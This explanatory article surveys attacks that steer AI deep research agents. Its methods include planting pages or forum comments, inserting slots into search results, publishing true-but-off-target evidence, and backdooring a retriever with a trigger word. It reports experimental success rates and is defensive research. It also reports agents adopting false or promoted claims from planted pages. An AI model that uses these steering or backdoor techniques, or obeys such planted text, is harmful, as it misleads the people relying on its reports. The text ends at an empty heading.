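# How attackers can steer what an AI research agent reads next

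## How a research agent decides what to read next

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching and reading the web over several rounds and then writing a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name Deep Research. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) say such a system is valuable because it reads for its user. It can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes, most of which the user would never open. But this reading also means that anyone who can get text in front of the agent can influence the report. Because earlier reading shapes later reading, they can also influence which other people's pages the agent finds.

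The agent starts with the root question, which is the question the user asked. It makes a plan, usually by splitting the root question into parts, and writes a first search query. The search engine returns a ranked list in which each entry has a title, a link and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The agent opens some of the entries, or none. The search results and any pages it opens are added to its context, the running text from which the underlying language model works, often along with notes the model has written for itself. The agent uses this context to write a follow-up query, and the cycle repeats until it stops and writes its report. Its reading path, which research papers usually call the trajectory, is the ordered record of its searches and the pages it opened.

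*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives a minimal example of the cycle. An agent had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. The agent then put her name into its next query, which found the answer.

Designs differ, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of systems that automate parts of research, describes them as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Commercial tools expose similar steps. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions for its web search tool: run a search, open a page, and find text within a page.

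### The loop in notation

Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGEO*, write the loop down compactly. Let Q be the root question and Hₜ the history after step t. At each step the agent picks one action aₜ on the basis of the history so far:

aₜ ∈ {SEARCH, CRAWL, ANSWER}, given Hₜ₋₁

SEARCH sends a new query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a link and a snippet. CRAWL fetches the page at one link. ANSWER ends the run and produces the response. The history Hₜ consists of Q, every query so far with its list of results, and the text of every opened page. The agent can crawl only links in Lₜ, the set of links it has observed in result lists and opened pages.

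This notation does not separate the parts of the history that supply facts from the parts that supply directions. The agent writes its next query from the same text that will become evidence in the report. Luo and colleagues treat this feedback as a separate trust boundary from the one between the agent and the web, because retrieved content can control the direction of the research as well as its findings.

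The older arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has no such feedback. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever that collects documents relevant to the query and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Each answer draws on a single search, and the query is normally the user's own question. A planted document can spoil the answers it is retrieved for, but there is no later search for it to redirect. By contrast, a deep research run has tens to hundreds of retrieval rounds, according to Luo and colleagues, and the agent writes the queries.

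How often a research agent searches depends on its underlying model. In work published in February 2026, Pezzuti and colleagues recorded the searches made by Search-R1, an open search agent, on about 7,400 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agent made 296 searches with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and about 18,400 with the 7-billion-parameter version. An attacker would have had few chances to steer what the smaller agent read.

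### Query, result, link

What the agent reads depends on how it words its query, which results it selects, and which links it follows from a page it already has open.

The query matters most because it determines which pages can appear at all. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (August 2026), Liu and Zhu ran six agents on the same fixed collection of documents with the same search tool. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Tongyi DeepResearch, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1. On average, the weakest agent retrieved 52% of the documents sufficient to answer a question, and the strongest retrieved 79%. Since the collection and search tool were identical, the difference had to come from the queries. On the 366 questions where only some agents found such a document, the agents that found one were right 74% of the time and the others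 2% of the time. Agents also tended to find useful documents in the first few searches or never, so a bad early direction is hard to make up for later.

In the same experiment, the median agent run used between 14 and 33 searches, depending on the model, but opened only one to three pages. Search snippets filled 66–85% of the context and opened pages only 2–16%. A page can therefore influence later queries without the agent opening it, because its snippet is already in the history. The snippets here ran to 512 tokens, or several hundred words, which is longer than a typical search listing. However, snippets dominated again when Liu and Zhu repeated the test on the open web.

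Some agents don't open pages at all. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (November 2026), Sharma and Suchdev had two agents each compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses 18 times. The agent built on gpt-5.6-terra opened official documents and searched inside them. The agent built on claude-sonnet-5 had a tool for fetching pages but never used it, and wrote all 18 of its reports from what the search results returned.

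The order of search results also affects which answer an agent adopts. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (November 2026) built small fictional worlds in which the first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. They swapped only the order of the right and wrong documents, and tested ten models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Qwen3-Next, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Nine models adopted the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for Fable 5 was unclear because of missing responses. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, so the models didn't need to search, Xiao and Yu detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next.

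That contrast suggests that order matters because the agent chooses what to open, though the two arrangements were not equally hard. The searching agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, and a real research agent has far more room to correct itself. Even opening the right document does not always help. When the wrong document came first and the agent opened the right one anyway, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in 58 trials, while MiniMax M2.5 adopted it in 66% of its trials.

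Agents use links inside an open page less than any other route to their next source, and this route is also the least supervised. A search engine ranks its results, but a page's author alone decides which links the page offers and how to describe them. In Ye and colleagues' 2026 experiment with planted, interlinked pages about invented products, GPT-5.1 followed such a link on 19% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 0%, with Qwen-3.6-27B in between.

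Several established practices affect these choices. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing pages or links so that they rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. Both are ordinary commercial work, and neither requires false statements. User-generated content is text that the public can add to a site, such as forum comments and wiki edits. Luo and colleagues point out that a popular discussion page already ranks well, so a person who adds a comment to it does not have to compete for a place in the results. Prompt injection is text in a page written as an instruction to the AI reading it. A poisoned page is one that an attacker has published or altered to influence an agent. It may contain only information and no injection, in which case a filter that looks for instructions will not detect it.

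### What search logs show about follow-up queries

Experiments like these cover a handful of agents on set tasks. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of search logs, provides the best evidence on ordinary use. It analyses 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for research agents, between June and December 2025. The service searches fixed snapshots of the web, and its logs do not record which models sent the queries. The study groups the requests into 3.97 million sessions by topic and timing. Nearly half the sessions had a single query. Of the rest, about 90% had ten queries or fewer, and most queries came within a minute of the previous one.

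Since agents leave no clicks behind, Ning and colleagues looked for traces of reading in the wording of the next query. Their measure, the context-driven term adoption rate, takes the words that are new in a query and asks what fraction of them already appeared in retrieved text. In symbols, for a query qₖ and its successor qₖ₊₁, ignoring common words such as "in" and "the":

new terms = Terms(qₖ₊₁) \ Terms(qₖ)

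adoption rate = |new terms ∩ C| / |new terms|

Here C is the set of words in the retrieved text. One version of the measure includes only text from the latest search, and the other includes all text returned since the session began. The logs did not store that text, so the researchers reran the queries to recover it.

In one pair of queries from the logs, "Recent climate data Durban" is followed by "Average temperature in Durban 2025". The new terms are "average", "temperature" and "2025". If the latest results contained "average" and "temperature" but not "2025", the rate for the latest search would be 2/3, or 67%. If an earlier search in the same session had returned a page containing "2025", the rate over the whole session would be 100%.

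Across the logs the whole-session rate averaged 54%, and the latest-search rate 49%. It varied a good deal with the kind of change the agent made to its query. Ning and colleagues had a language model, gpt-5-nano, sort the changes into four types:

| Change to the query | Share of changes | Example from the logs | Whole-session adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 22% | "Recent climate data Durban" → "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 78% |
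| Moving to a related aspect | 37% | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels" → "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 70% |
| Broadening | 9% | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship" → "Hitler's dictatorship" | 53% |
| Near-repetition | 32% | "Handi-Snacks parent company" → "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 21% |

The 54% average somewhat understates the overlap for queries that aren't near-repetitions. The measure assigns zero to any query that adds no new words, and near-repetitions, which make up a third of all changes, often don't add any. Without them, the average for the other three types, weighted by frequency, is about 70%.

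Broadening was the rarest change in every kind of session, whether the agent was looking up facts, working out a procedure or analysing a question, and never reached 11%. Nearly half the time, the agent narrowed again straight afterwards. *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrieval for search agents, found a similar pattern in 26,482 runs of a single agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. Consecutive queries stayed close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.66, against 0.24 for queries from unrelated runs (1 means identical). All ten results of the first search were new to the agent, but from the eighth search onwards only about four in ten were. Because consecutive queries stay so close, a sudden drift away from the root question may seem a useful warning sign. The same closeness means that an agent that starts in a skewed direction may not step back unprompted, although the logs don't record which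 sessions ended in good answers.

Word overlap does not prove that a page caused a query, as Ning and colleagues acknowledge. The word may have come from the language model's training or from the root question, which the logs do not contain. It may also be common in writing on the topic, in which case almost any relevant page would include it.

In a study published in July 2026, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested how much each passage an agent reads affects the rest of its run. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions answerable from Wikipedia. For each passage the agent had read, they deleted only that passage, replayed the run from that point, and compared the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next query's results, and the number of searches. The median effect was zero on all three measures. Deleting a passage made the run worse on a combined score for about 37% of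 passages, but the average effect across all passages was also close to zero, so part of that figure probably reflects how easily any small change can make a run better or worse.

In a separate count by the same researchers, names and topics concentrated in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. This suggests that some passages influence the next query by supplying names and topics to search for, which fits the Hawaii case, where the useful part of the passage was a name. The count is again a correlation, from a small model limited to four searches per question, and the rates may be quite different in a commercial agent.

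## How a report can be accurate and still be steered

A planted page can harm a report in three ways, and only one of them requires a false sentence. In an invented example, a town council asks a research agent whether to buy electric or hydrogen buses. Half of the relevant web pages favour each option.

The most obvious harm is a false claim, as when the agent reads about a safety test that never took place and reports that an electric model failed it.

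Steering can also change the report's conclusion. Every sentence in the report is true, but the agent recommends hydrogen because it has read mostly about hydrogen's advantages. Without the planted page, it would have judged the options equally good.

Shifted coverage is the hardest harm to notice. The report's sentences are true and the agent still concludes that neither option is better, but it spent most of its reading on hydrogen. The council gets a detailed account of hydrogen refuelling and one paragraph on electric buses, and may never learn that a neighbouring town has run electric buses for years. This matters even when the conclusion is sound, because people also use a report to learn what their options are and what to ask next.

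True statements can mislead even without AI. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, describes a conservative German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. Half the respondents considered ARD's political programmes balanced, and 22% thought they leaned left. The newspaper printed both figures but left out the 19% who considered ARD conservative. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, cites research in which removing facts step by step turned real news into misinformation.

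### Measuring the shift

No single sentence reveals shifted coverage, so measuring it means comparing what the agent read with what it would otherwise have read. One suitable measure is the total variation distance, a standard way to compare two distributions. First sort the sources into categories, for example by the option they favour. Let P(k) be the share of the agent's reading that falls in category k in clean runs, which are runs of the same agent on the same question with no poisoned page present. Let Q(k) be the same share in attacked runs. The distance is

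d(P, Q) = ½ × Σₖ |P(k) − Q(k)|

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets of runs have no category in common. Suppose that a clean run on the bus question reads five pages favouring each option, and a steered run reads nine favouring hydrogen and one favouring electric. Then

d = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4

In every ten pages the agent reads, four about electric have been replaced by four about hydrogen. All ten pages may be accurate, and so may every sentence the agent writes from them.

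The result depends on how the pages are categorised. If every page is its own category, two balanced runs that happen to open different pages are at distance 1. Sorting by publisher shows whether one owner's pages dominate the reading, while sorting by the option each page favours requires someone to judge every page. The result also depends on what counts as reading. For agents like those Liu and Zhu tested, which read mostly search snippets, counting only opened pages would miss most of what the agent saw.

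Chance also affects the number. If each of the ten pages in the bus example were an independent coin toss between the two options, two clean runs would be 0.18 apart on average, and about 12% of such pairs would be at least 0.4 apart. Comparing one clean run with one suspicious run therefore proves little. Pooling ten runs of each kind reduces the average distance due to chance to about 0.06. Real agents probably vary more than coin tosses, because what they read early affects what they read later. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examines 8,092 pairs of runs, all from a deployed company system, in which the responses diverged. In 43.9% of the pairs, the first difference was in the number, type or content of the searches. These differences arose without an attacker, so a useful test has to compare clean runs with one another before comparing them with attacked runs.

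A clean run is not necessarily fair either. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep research agents and found that the agents gave highly one-sided answers to debate questions. The distance measures how far an attack shifted the agent's usual reading, which may already have been skewed.

### What citation checks test

A citation check tests whether the source supports each cited sentence in a report. The steered bus report would get a perfect score because the check covers only what the agent wrote, so it would not detect that the agent never opened the four electric-bus pages.

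Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepFact* that such checks confuse "supported by a text" with "supported by scientific consensus", since the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They propose a verification agent that searches the wider literature for evidence on each claim. This should catch a sentence that rests on one unrepresentative study. But the agent still checks claims one at a time, and every sentence in the bus report would pass that check too.

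Wider checking is also difficult. When Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI verifiers.

A poisoned page can also pass a citation check because, as Luo and colleagues point out, the check tests whether the report matches its source, not whether the source is reliable. Many reports fail even this check. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured citation accuracy of 40–80% across systems. They also found that some deep research agents cited their sources thoroughly and were still one-sided, so better citation would not have fixed that problem.

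### True evidence for the wrong question

An attacker can cause an error without publishing anything false. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested this by planting true answers to questions slightly different from the one the agent was asked. For example, an agent asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

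The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote each question so that it kept its subject but had a different answer. They then added documents that truthfully answered the rewritten version to the agent's search results, and asked the original question. The experiment, published in August 2026, used three models and ran each question three times with the added documents and three times without. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

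| Model | xbench | GAIA | BrowseComp+ | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | −17.3 | −8.7 | −7.7 | −2.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.3 | −5.7 | −9.7 | −6.4 | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.3 | −5.3 | +9.3 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 5.9 points over the twelve pairs, but nearly all of it comes from two of the models. Gemini 3 Flash lost a little on three benchmarks and gained on the fourth, where in at least one case it used the planted answer as a clue to the right one. The difference between models may be partly due to which documents the agents opened. On xbench, planted snippets appeared in all 100 runs examined for each of Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash, but Tongyi opened a planted document in 74 of its runs and Gemini in only 2.

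Some of the damage came from planted documents changing what the agent looked for next. For one question, Tongyi DeepResearch had to find a compound's identification number in the chemical database PubChem, but the planted document gave a molecular weight instead. The agent correctly identified the figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

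The researchers told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to specify what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On xbench, this instruction reduced the share of runs that ended with the planted answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the planted documents present hardly improved, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

These results show that screening out false pages is not enough, but the agent's final answer was wrong, so they are not an example of a fully accurate report with a changed conclusion. A strict citation check could catch such an error, since the cited page does not support the answer to the question asked. The experiment also did not test how hard it is to get a document ranked in a real search engine, because the researchers mixed their documents into the results themselves to avoid publishing material that could contaminate the benchmarks.

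Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways to exploit the weakness. A seller could publish accurate product pages that closely match a common request but fail one of its conditions. An AI developer could publish true pages close to benchmark questions to lower competitors' scores.

### Promotion or attack

Steering an agent with pages that contain nothing false can look like ordinary marketing. Companies publish flattering pages and campaigners choose examples that suit them, and few people would call either an attack. On this view, a research agent, like any reader, has to look for the other side itself.

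The objection is partly right. Luo and colleagues describe a continuum from legitimate optimisation to malicious manipulation. Intent to influence doesn't distinguish the two, since every advertiser has it, and the same technique can be used for either. Ye and colleagues present their interlinked product pages as a form of GEO, but they also call them an influence risk and have withheld the complete code.

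But an agent's user is in a weaker position than an ordinary reader. Someone who opens a manufacturer's website can see who runs it and decide to look elsewhere. The council receives a finished report and cannot see which pages the agent would have read without the interference. Selective truth also carries little risk for whoever uses it. According to *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, cherry-picked facts can mislead as much as false ones, but readers often judge them far less harshly.

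A campaign that says nothing false about a product may still mislead readers about who is speaking. Ye and colleagues used one product description to write pages in the style of an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. Even if the product were real and every specification correct, the pages would imply that a reviewer, an expert and a journalist had each examined it independently. An agent that treated them as six independent sources would describe the product correctly but overestimate how much evidence supported that description.

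It is reasonable to call influence an attack when it depends on hiding something, such as common ownership or payment, that would make a careful reader trust the page less. A manufacturer that publishes fifty accurate pages under its own name is promoting its product, even if those pages crowd out others. If it publishes the same facts under six invented identities, it is attacking the agent's ability to weigh evidence. This test leaves hard cases, such as a product page that fails one condition of a request but otherwise matches it. The page hides nothing and succeeds only if the agent is careless.

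The distance could be 0.4 whether or not anyone did wrong, because it measures what the user lost. Even open promotion can become a problem when many sellers do it, because once some gain from shaping what agents read, the rest have a reason to copy them. Luo and colleagues therefore count fair ranking as a separate security goal, which means that owners' adversarial optimisation should not decide where products appear in a comparison.

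### What experiments have measured

False claims are the easiest harm to score, and the evidence on them is strong. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents supporting a conclusion they had confirmed was false, and counted only reports that endorsed it. They tested Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, running each open agent with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. In results published in July 2026, one planted document raised the average share of reports endorsing the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. The researchers had kept only documents that five models, including the three used in the open agents, identified as misleading when asked to verify them. The same models were much less reliable when they encountered the documents during research.

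Changed conclusions are harder to measure separately from false claims, because experimenters usually plant fictional material. Ye and colleagues counted how often agents recommended a product that does not exist, so every success also involved a false claim. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored how much of a report matched the attacker's "false, biased, or misleading" narrative, so the score does not distinguish untrue claims from slanted ones. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) separately measures whether the agent receives the altered page, cites it, and mentions the promoted name. These measures are more precise, but an agent can do all three without changing its verdict.

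Experiments rarely measure how attacks shift a report's coverage. Ye and colleagues recorded visits to the planted pages but not which other pages the agent would have read instead. Luo and colleagues found more than ten incompatible measures of success in 34 studies. The measures they name, such as citation rate and improvement in rank, do not show which sources dropped out.

An experiment by Xiao and Yu shows why an agent's reading and its answers need to be measured separately. They gave agents a wrong hypothesis as if it came from the user, and recorded whether any document supporting the right answer still appeared in the search results. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs where this happened fell by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share did not change but accuracy still fell by 15.2 points, so the error came after the search.

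*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of shifted coverage, although the study planted no documents and changed only the order of real ones. The agent, the public Open Deep Research system running Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, investigated 36 disputed claims using a fixed collection of documents for and against each one. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but supporting documents were ranked first in one run and opposing documents in the other. By the fourth search, the agent was writing different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had selected a different sequence of documents in 75.0%. Both runs used the same random draws, and the model's response to any repeated input was fixed, so these differences came from the ordering and not from chance.

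Xiao and colleagues also scored each document from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orderings. The gap was smaller on a set of medical questions. On the same scale, the clean and steered bus runs would differ by 0.8. Xiao and colleagues scored the documents, not the finished reports, so the experiment does not show how often the new reading path changed the conclusion.

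## Getting planted text into the search results

A poisoned page has no effect until a search returns it or the agent follows a link to it. Luo and colleagues rank attackers by how much they control of what the agent receives. Four of their levels are ways to get text in front of it:

| What the attacker controls | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New pages of their own | A product website | The page has to rank for queries the attacker can't see |
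| Text on someone else's page | A comment on a popular forum thread | Moderators may remove it |
| A slot in the search results | An advert, or a compromised search proxy | The attacker has to buy the slot or break in |
| The search tool | A tampered ranking model | The victim has to install it |

The 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed focus mainly on attackers who publish new pages. Few cover edits or result slots, and none covers an attacker who controls the search service or the other tools an agent depends on.

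### Publishing new pages

Anyone can publish a page, but its author cannot see what the agent will search for. In the bus example, an attacker could probably guess the council's root question, but the agent might search for the price of hydrogen refuelling stations, then how batteries perform in winter, then a supplier it has just come across. A general page promoting hydrogen buses may rank well for none of these queries. Luo and colleagues call this the retrieval barrier. Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation mostly avoid it because, as *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* points out, they generally assume the attacker can already write to the collection the system searches.

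On the other hand, an agent that searches many times gives the page many chances. If the page has probability p of appearing for any one query, and the queries are independent, then its chance of appearing at least once in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and 50 queries, this comes to 64%. The real figure would be lower because follow-up queries resemble one another, so a page missing from one query's results will tend to be missing from the next. But an attacker who covers a topic broadly does not have to predict any particular query.

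Luo and colleagues cite two attacks from 2026 that make it even easier to get planted text retrieved. InceptionRAG uses documents that a retrieval system still finds after it rewrites the user's query. The other attack needs only public access to an embedding model, which some search systems use to compare the meaning of a query with that of a page. Neither result settles how well a new page would rank on the open web, where it also competes with established sites.

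SEO can help a new page past this barrier, but ranking well is hard enough to sustain an industry worth more than $80 billion a year, according to a newspaper report cited by the same Cornell Tech study. GEO mainly matters afterwards, when the model decides which of the retrieved pages to use. Authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations can all help. Luo and colleagues report that the methods in the 2024 paper that first formalised GEO increased the visibility of content in AI answers by up to 40%.

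That figure is weak evidence of a new page's chance of entering a reading path. GEO experiments mostly give the model a fixed set of top search results, so they measure how well a page does once it has been found. Most also use a single round of ranking, with no follow-up queries or cross-checking.

### Editing pages that agents already read

Three researchers at Cornell Tech tested what an attacker gains by adding text to a page that already ranks well. They call the attack WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. Their paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first appeared in May 2026.

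The first experiment tested whether differently worded questions lead agents to the same pages. It used 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one topic, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, choosing antivirus software or finding brunch. GPT-5.1 wrote many of the questions as rewordings of one another. Three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered them using GPT-4o-mini and Google results.

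User-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The researchers called a user-generated page recurring if it came up for at least two questions in the same group. STORM retrieved 163 recurring pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, and each agent had recurring pages in at least 10 of the 11 groups. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 were also recurring for STORM.

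So an attacker doesn't need to know which queries an agent will write, only which page many of them lead to. Finding such a page is easier for some topics than for others. STORM had 48 recurring pages for cancelling Comcast, a topic people go to forums for advice about, but only one for weight-loss supplements.

For each topic, the researchers took the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often. Whenever a search returned that page, their software inserted about 13 words recommending an invented product or business into its snippet, so the researchers posted nothing on the live web. A typical snippet was about 25 words long before the addition, so the planted text made up roughly a third of what the agent saw of the page.

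| Result of editing one page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product or business | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

In the detailed results of this study, its best-known figure, 38–51% (the last row), is the share of reports that named the invented product or business being promoted, counting only runs in which the search returned the edited page. Luo and colleagues instead describe it as the share of reports that cited the page, and the study's own abstract uses similar wording. Among all reports, 22–37% named the product or business and 34–61% cited the page.

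The abstract also gives a citation rate of 30–53% for an attack on an entire subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject). In the results, those figures come from a test with three edited threads. They too are the share of runs that named the entity, counting only runs that retrieved an edited page.

The three agents differ because they handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM puts every snippet into its notes and cited the edited page every time a search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest in meaning to the section it is writing, which excluded some of the planted text. Editing three pages instead of one raised the share of all reports naming the invented entity to between 33% and 46%.

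The length and subject of the planted text also mattered. On the Comcast questions, eight words usually got the page cited but seldom got the name into the report. One sentence of about 20 words brought Co-STORM and STORM close to their highest rates. When an agent had retrieved the page, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the model is more likely to treat unknown cryptocurrencies as untrustworthy.

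The main test favors the attacker by assuming that the search engine would choose the planted sentence for its snippet, which a person posting a comment cannot arrange. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which agents received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 planted words at the end. They edited three pages per topic. The planted text made up 0.5–4% of what the agents retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports named the invented entity. This is better evidence that the attack works than the more widely quoted snippet results.

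Two other choices probably helped the attack. The researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own search records, whereas a real attacker would have to run the agent or guess from ordinary searches. The model that wrote the planted text had also seen 80% of the questions in each group. But the researchers put the text in the least prominent position, while a real attacker could use fake votes to move a comment up the page.

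They did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing the planted text online, but they did compare what those agents cite. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, and the agent often cited the same pages repeatedly. For OpenAI Deep Research, running o4-mini-deep-research, it made up only 3 of 748 citations. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but this evidence suggests that a forum comment is much less likely to influence it than Gemini's.

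### Controlling a slot in the results

An attacker who controls a slot in the search results can make a page appear for any search, without needing it to rank. Two studies give the attacker different degrees of this control.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, added one unreliable website to the results of an agent's first search only, placing it last, after five genuine results. They wrote 300 test cases, divided equally between misinformation, biased content, advertising, prompt injection and harmful advice, and tested 17 models in September and November 2025. They inserted the site to simulate bad search results without manipulating a real search engine, so the findings also apply to a page that reached the results by another route.

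With GPT-4.1-mini, the planted site produced the intended harm in 90.5% of cases when the system searched for the user's question and answered from the results. The rate was 77.8% when the model could choose up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a small deep research system that split the question and searched in several rounds. The lowest rate Dong and colleagues highlight was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches. The researchers kept only cases that had already fooled an agent running Qwen3-8B, so a randomly chosen planted page would presumably cause the intended harm less often.

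The deep research system resisted the planted site better than the simpler agent did, largely because it searched more. When Dong and colleagues forced the simpler agent to make nine searches, the planted site succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 74% when the agent could stop early. With nine forced searches, the planted site succeeded against the deep research system in 46% of cases. Additional searches bring in genuine pages, which can contradict the planted one.

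The reports gave users little reason for suspicion. When agents chose their own searches, an AI judge rated their answers slightly more helpful with the planted site than without it (92.2 versus 91.4 out of 100). Warning the model about unreliable sites did little to stop the attack. A separate filter, also running GPT-4.1-mini, roughly halved the attack's success rate but detected only 44% of the planted sites.

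More searching helps in this experiment partly because the later searches return no planted text. *Breadcrumbing Search Agents*, an August 2026 paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, describes an attack that removes this advantage. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the attacker adds one result to every search and coordinates these results over the whole run. This succeeds significantly more often than planting a single page, which often loses its effect when the agent follows up and cross-checks.

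The arithmetic shows why. Suppose each search returns k genuine results, all different, and the agent makes n searches. The planted share of everything returned is

one planted result in total: 1 / (nk + 1)

one planted result per search: 1 / (k + 1)

If an agent runs six searches and each returns five genuine results, a single planted result makes up about 3% of what the agent receives. If an attacker adds one planted result to every search, the share is about 17%, however many searches the agent runs. The agent also meets a planted result each time it tries to check an earlier one. Luo and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure an attacker's power by the number of results inserted per round, not by the total.

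The planted text's share of what an agent retrieves cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the WARP snippet test, the planted words were at most about 3% of the retrieved text, and only 0.1% for Co-STORM, but they still got into many reports. Success probably also depends on whether other pages contradict the planted claim. An agent that keeps searching may find evidence against a false medical claim, but it won't find bad reviews of an invented restaurant. This fits Dong and colleagues' results, in which hard-to-verify misinformation was the most successful of five types.

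Extra searching may help even less against true but one-sided pages, which other sources have no reason to contradict.

### Controlling the search tool

An attacker who supplies the search tool can choose what the agent reads without planting any text. Organisations often download a retriever, the model that ranks documents, to search their own collections. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested this attack using a retriever with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

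The kind of retriever they used converts the search input x and each document d into lists of numbers, and scores the document by how similar the two lists are:

score(x, d) = sim(f(x), g(d))

The agent receives the documents with the highest scores. Xu and colleagues retrained f and g so that normal questions still gave normal results, but any question containing the word "author" returned a document they had chosen, an article on Pavia Cathedral. They did not change the agent or the documents.

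An attack like this has to keep working as the agent writes new queries. In their system, which followed the design of an earlier search agent called Agentic-R, it does so because every search combines the root question Q with the latest query qₜ:

xₜ = Q + qₜ

A trigger word in Q is therefore present in every round, whatever the agent decides to look for next.

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues published tests of two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, on 1,000 questions from each of two standard collections, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. When the trigger was present, the cathedral article was among the top three results in every round for 99.8–100% of questions. Without the trigger, it appeared for 1.8–2.7% of questions. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 22 to 30 points when the trigger was present. The agent also made about one more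 search per question, but the extra searches did not restore answer quality.

Other versions of the compromised retriever were trained to withhold useful documents or to keep the agent searching. In the strongest test of prolonged searching, the agent ran 78–88% more searches and gave worse answers. Ordinary questions can set off such a backdoor because many contain the trigger word "author". Retraining the compromised retriever on clean examples did not remove the behaviour.

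An article on Pavia Cathedral is useless for nearly all of these questions, so the damage was easy to see. A subtler attacker could choose an accurate document that favours one side. A search for poisoned pages would then find nothing, because every document would be genuine.

The experiment used local document collections, so it doesn't show that someone could do this to a commercial research agent. An agent that relies on Google has no retriever for its operator to download. The risk is more direct for organisations that run an agent over their own files with a public retriever. A design that searched with the agent's query alone might also lose the trigger after the first round, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

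### Showing agents a different page

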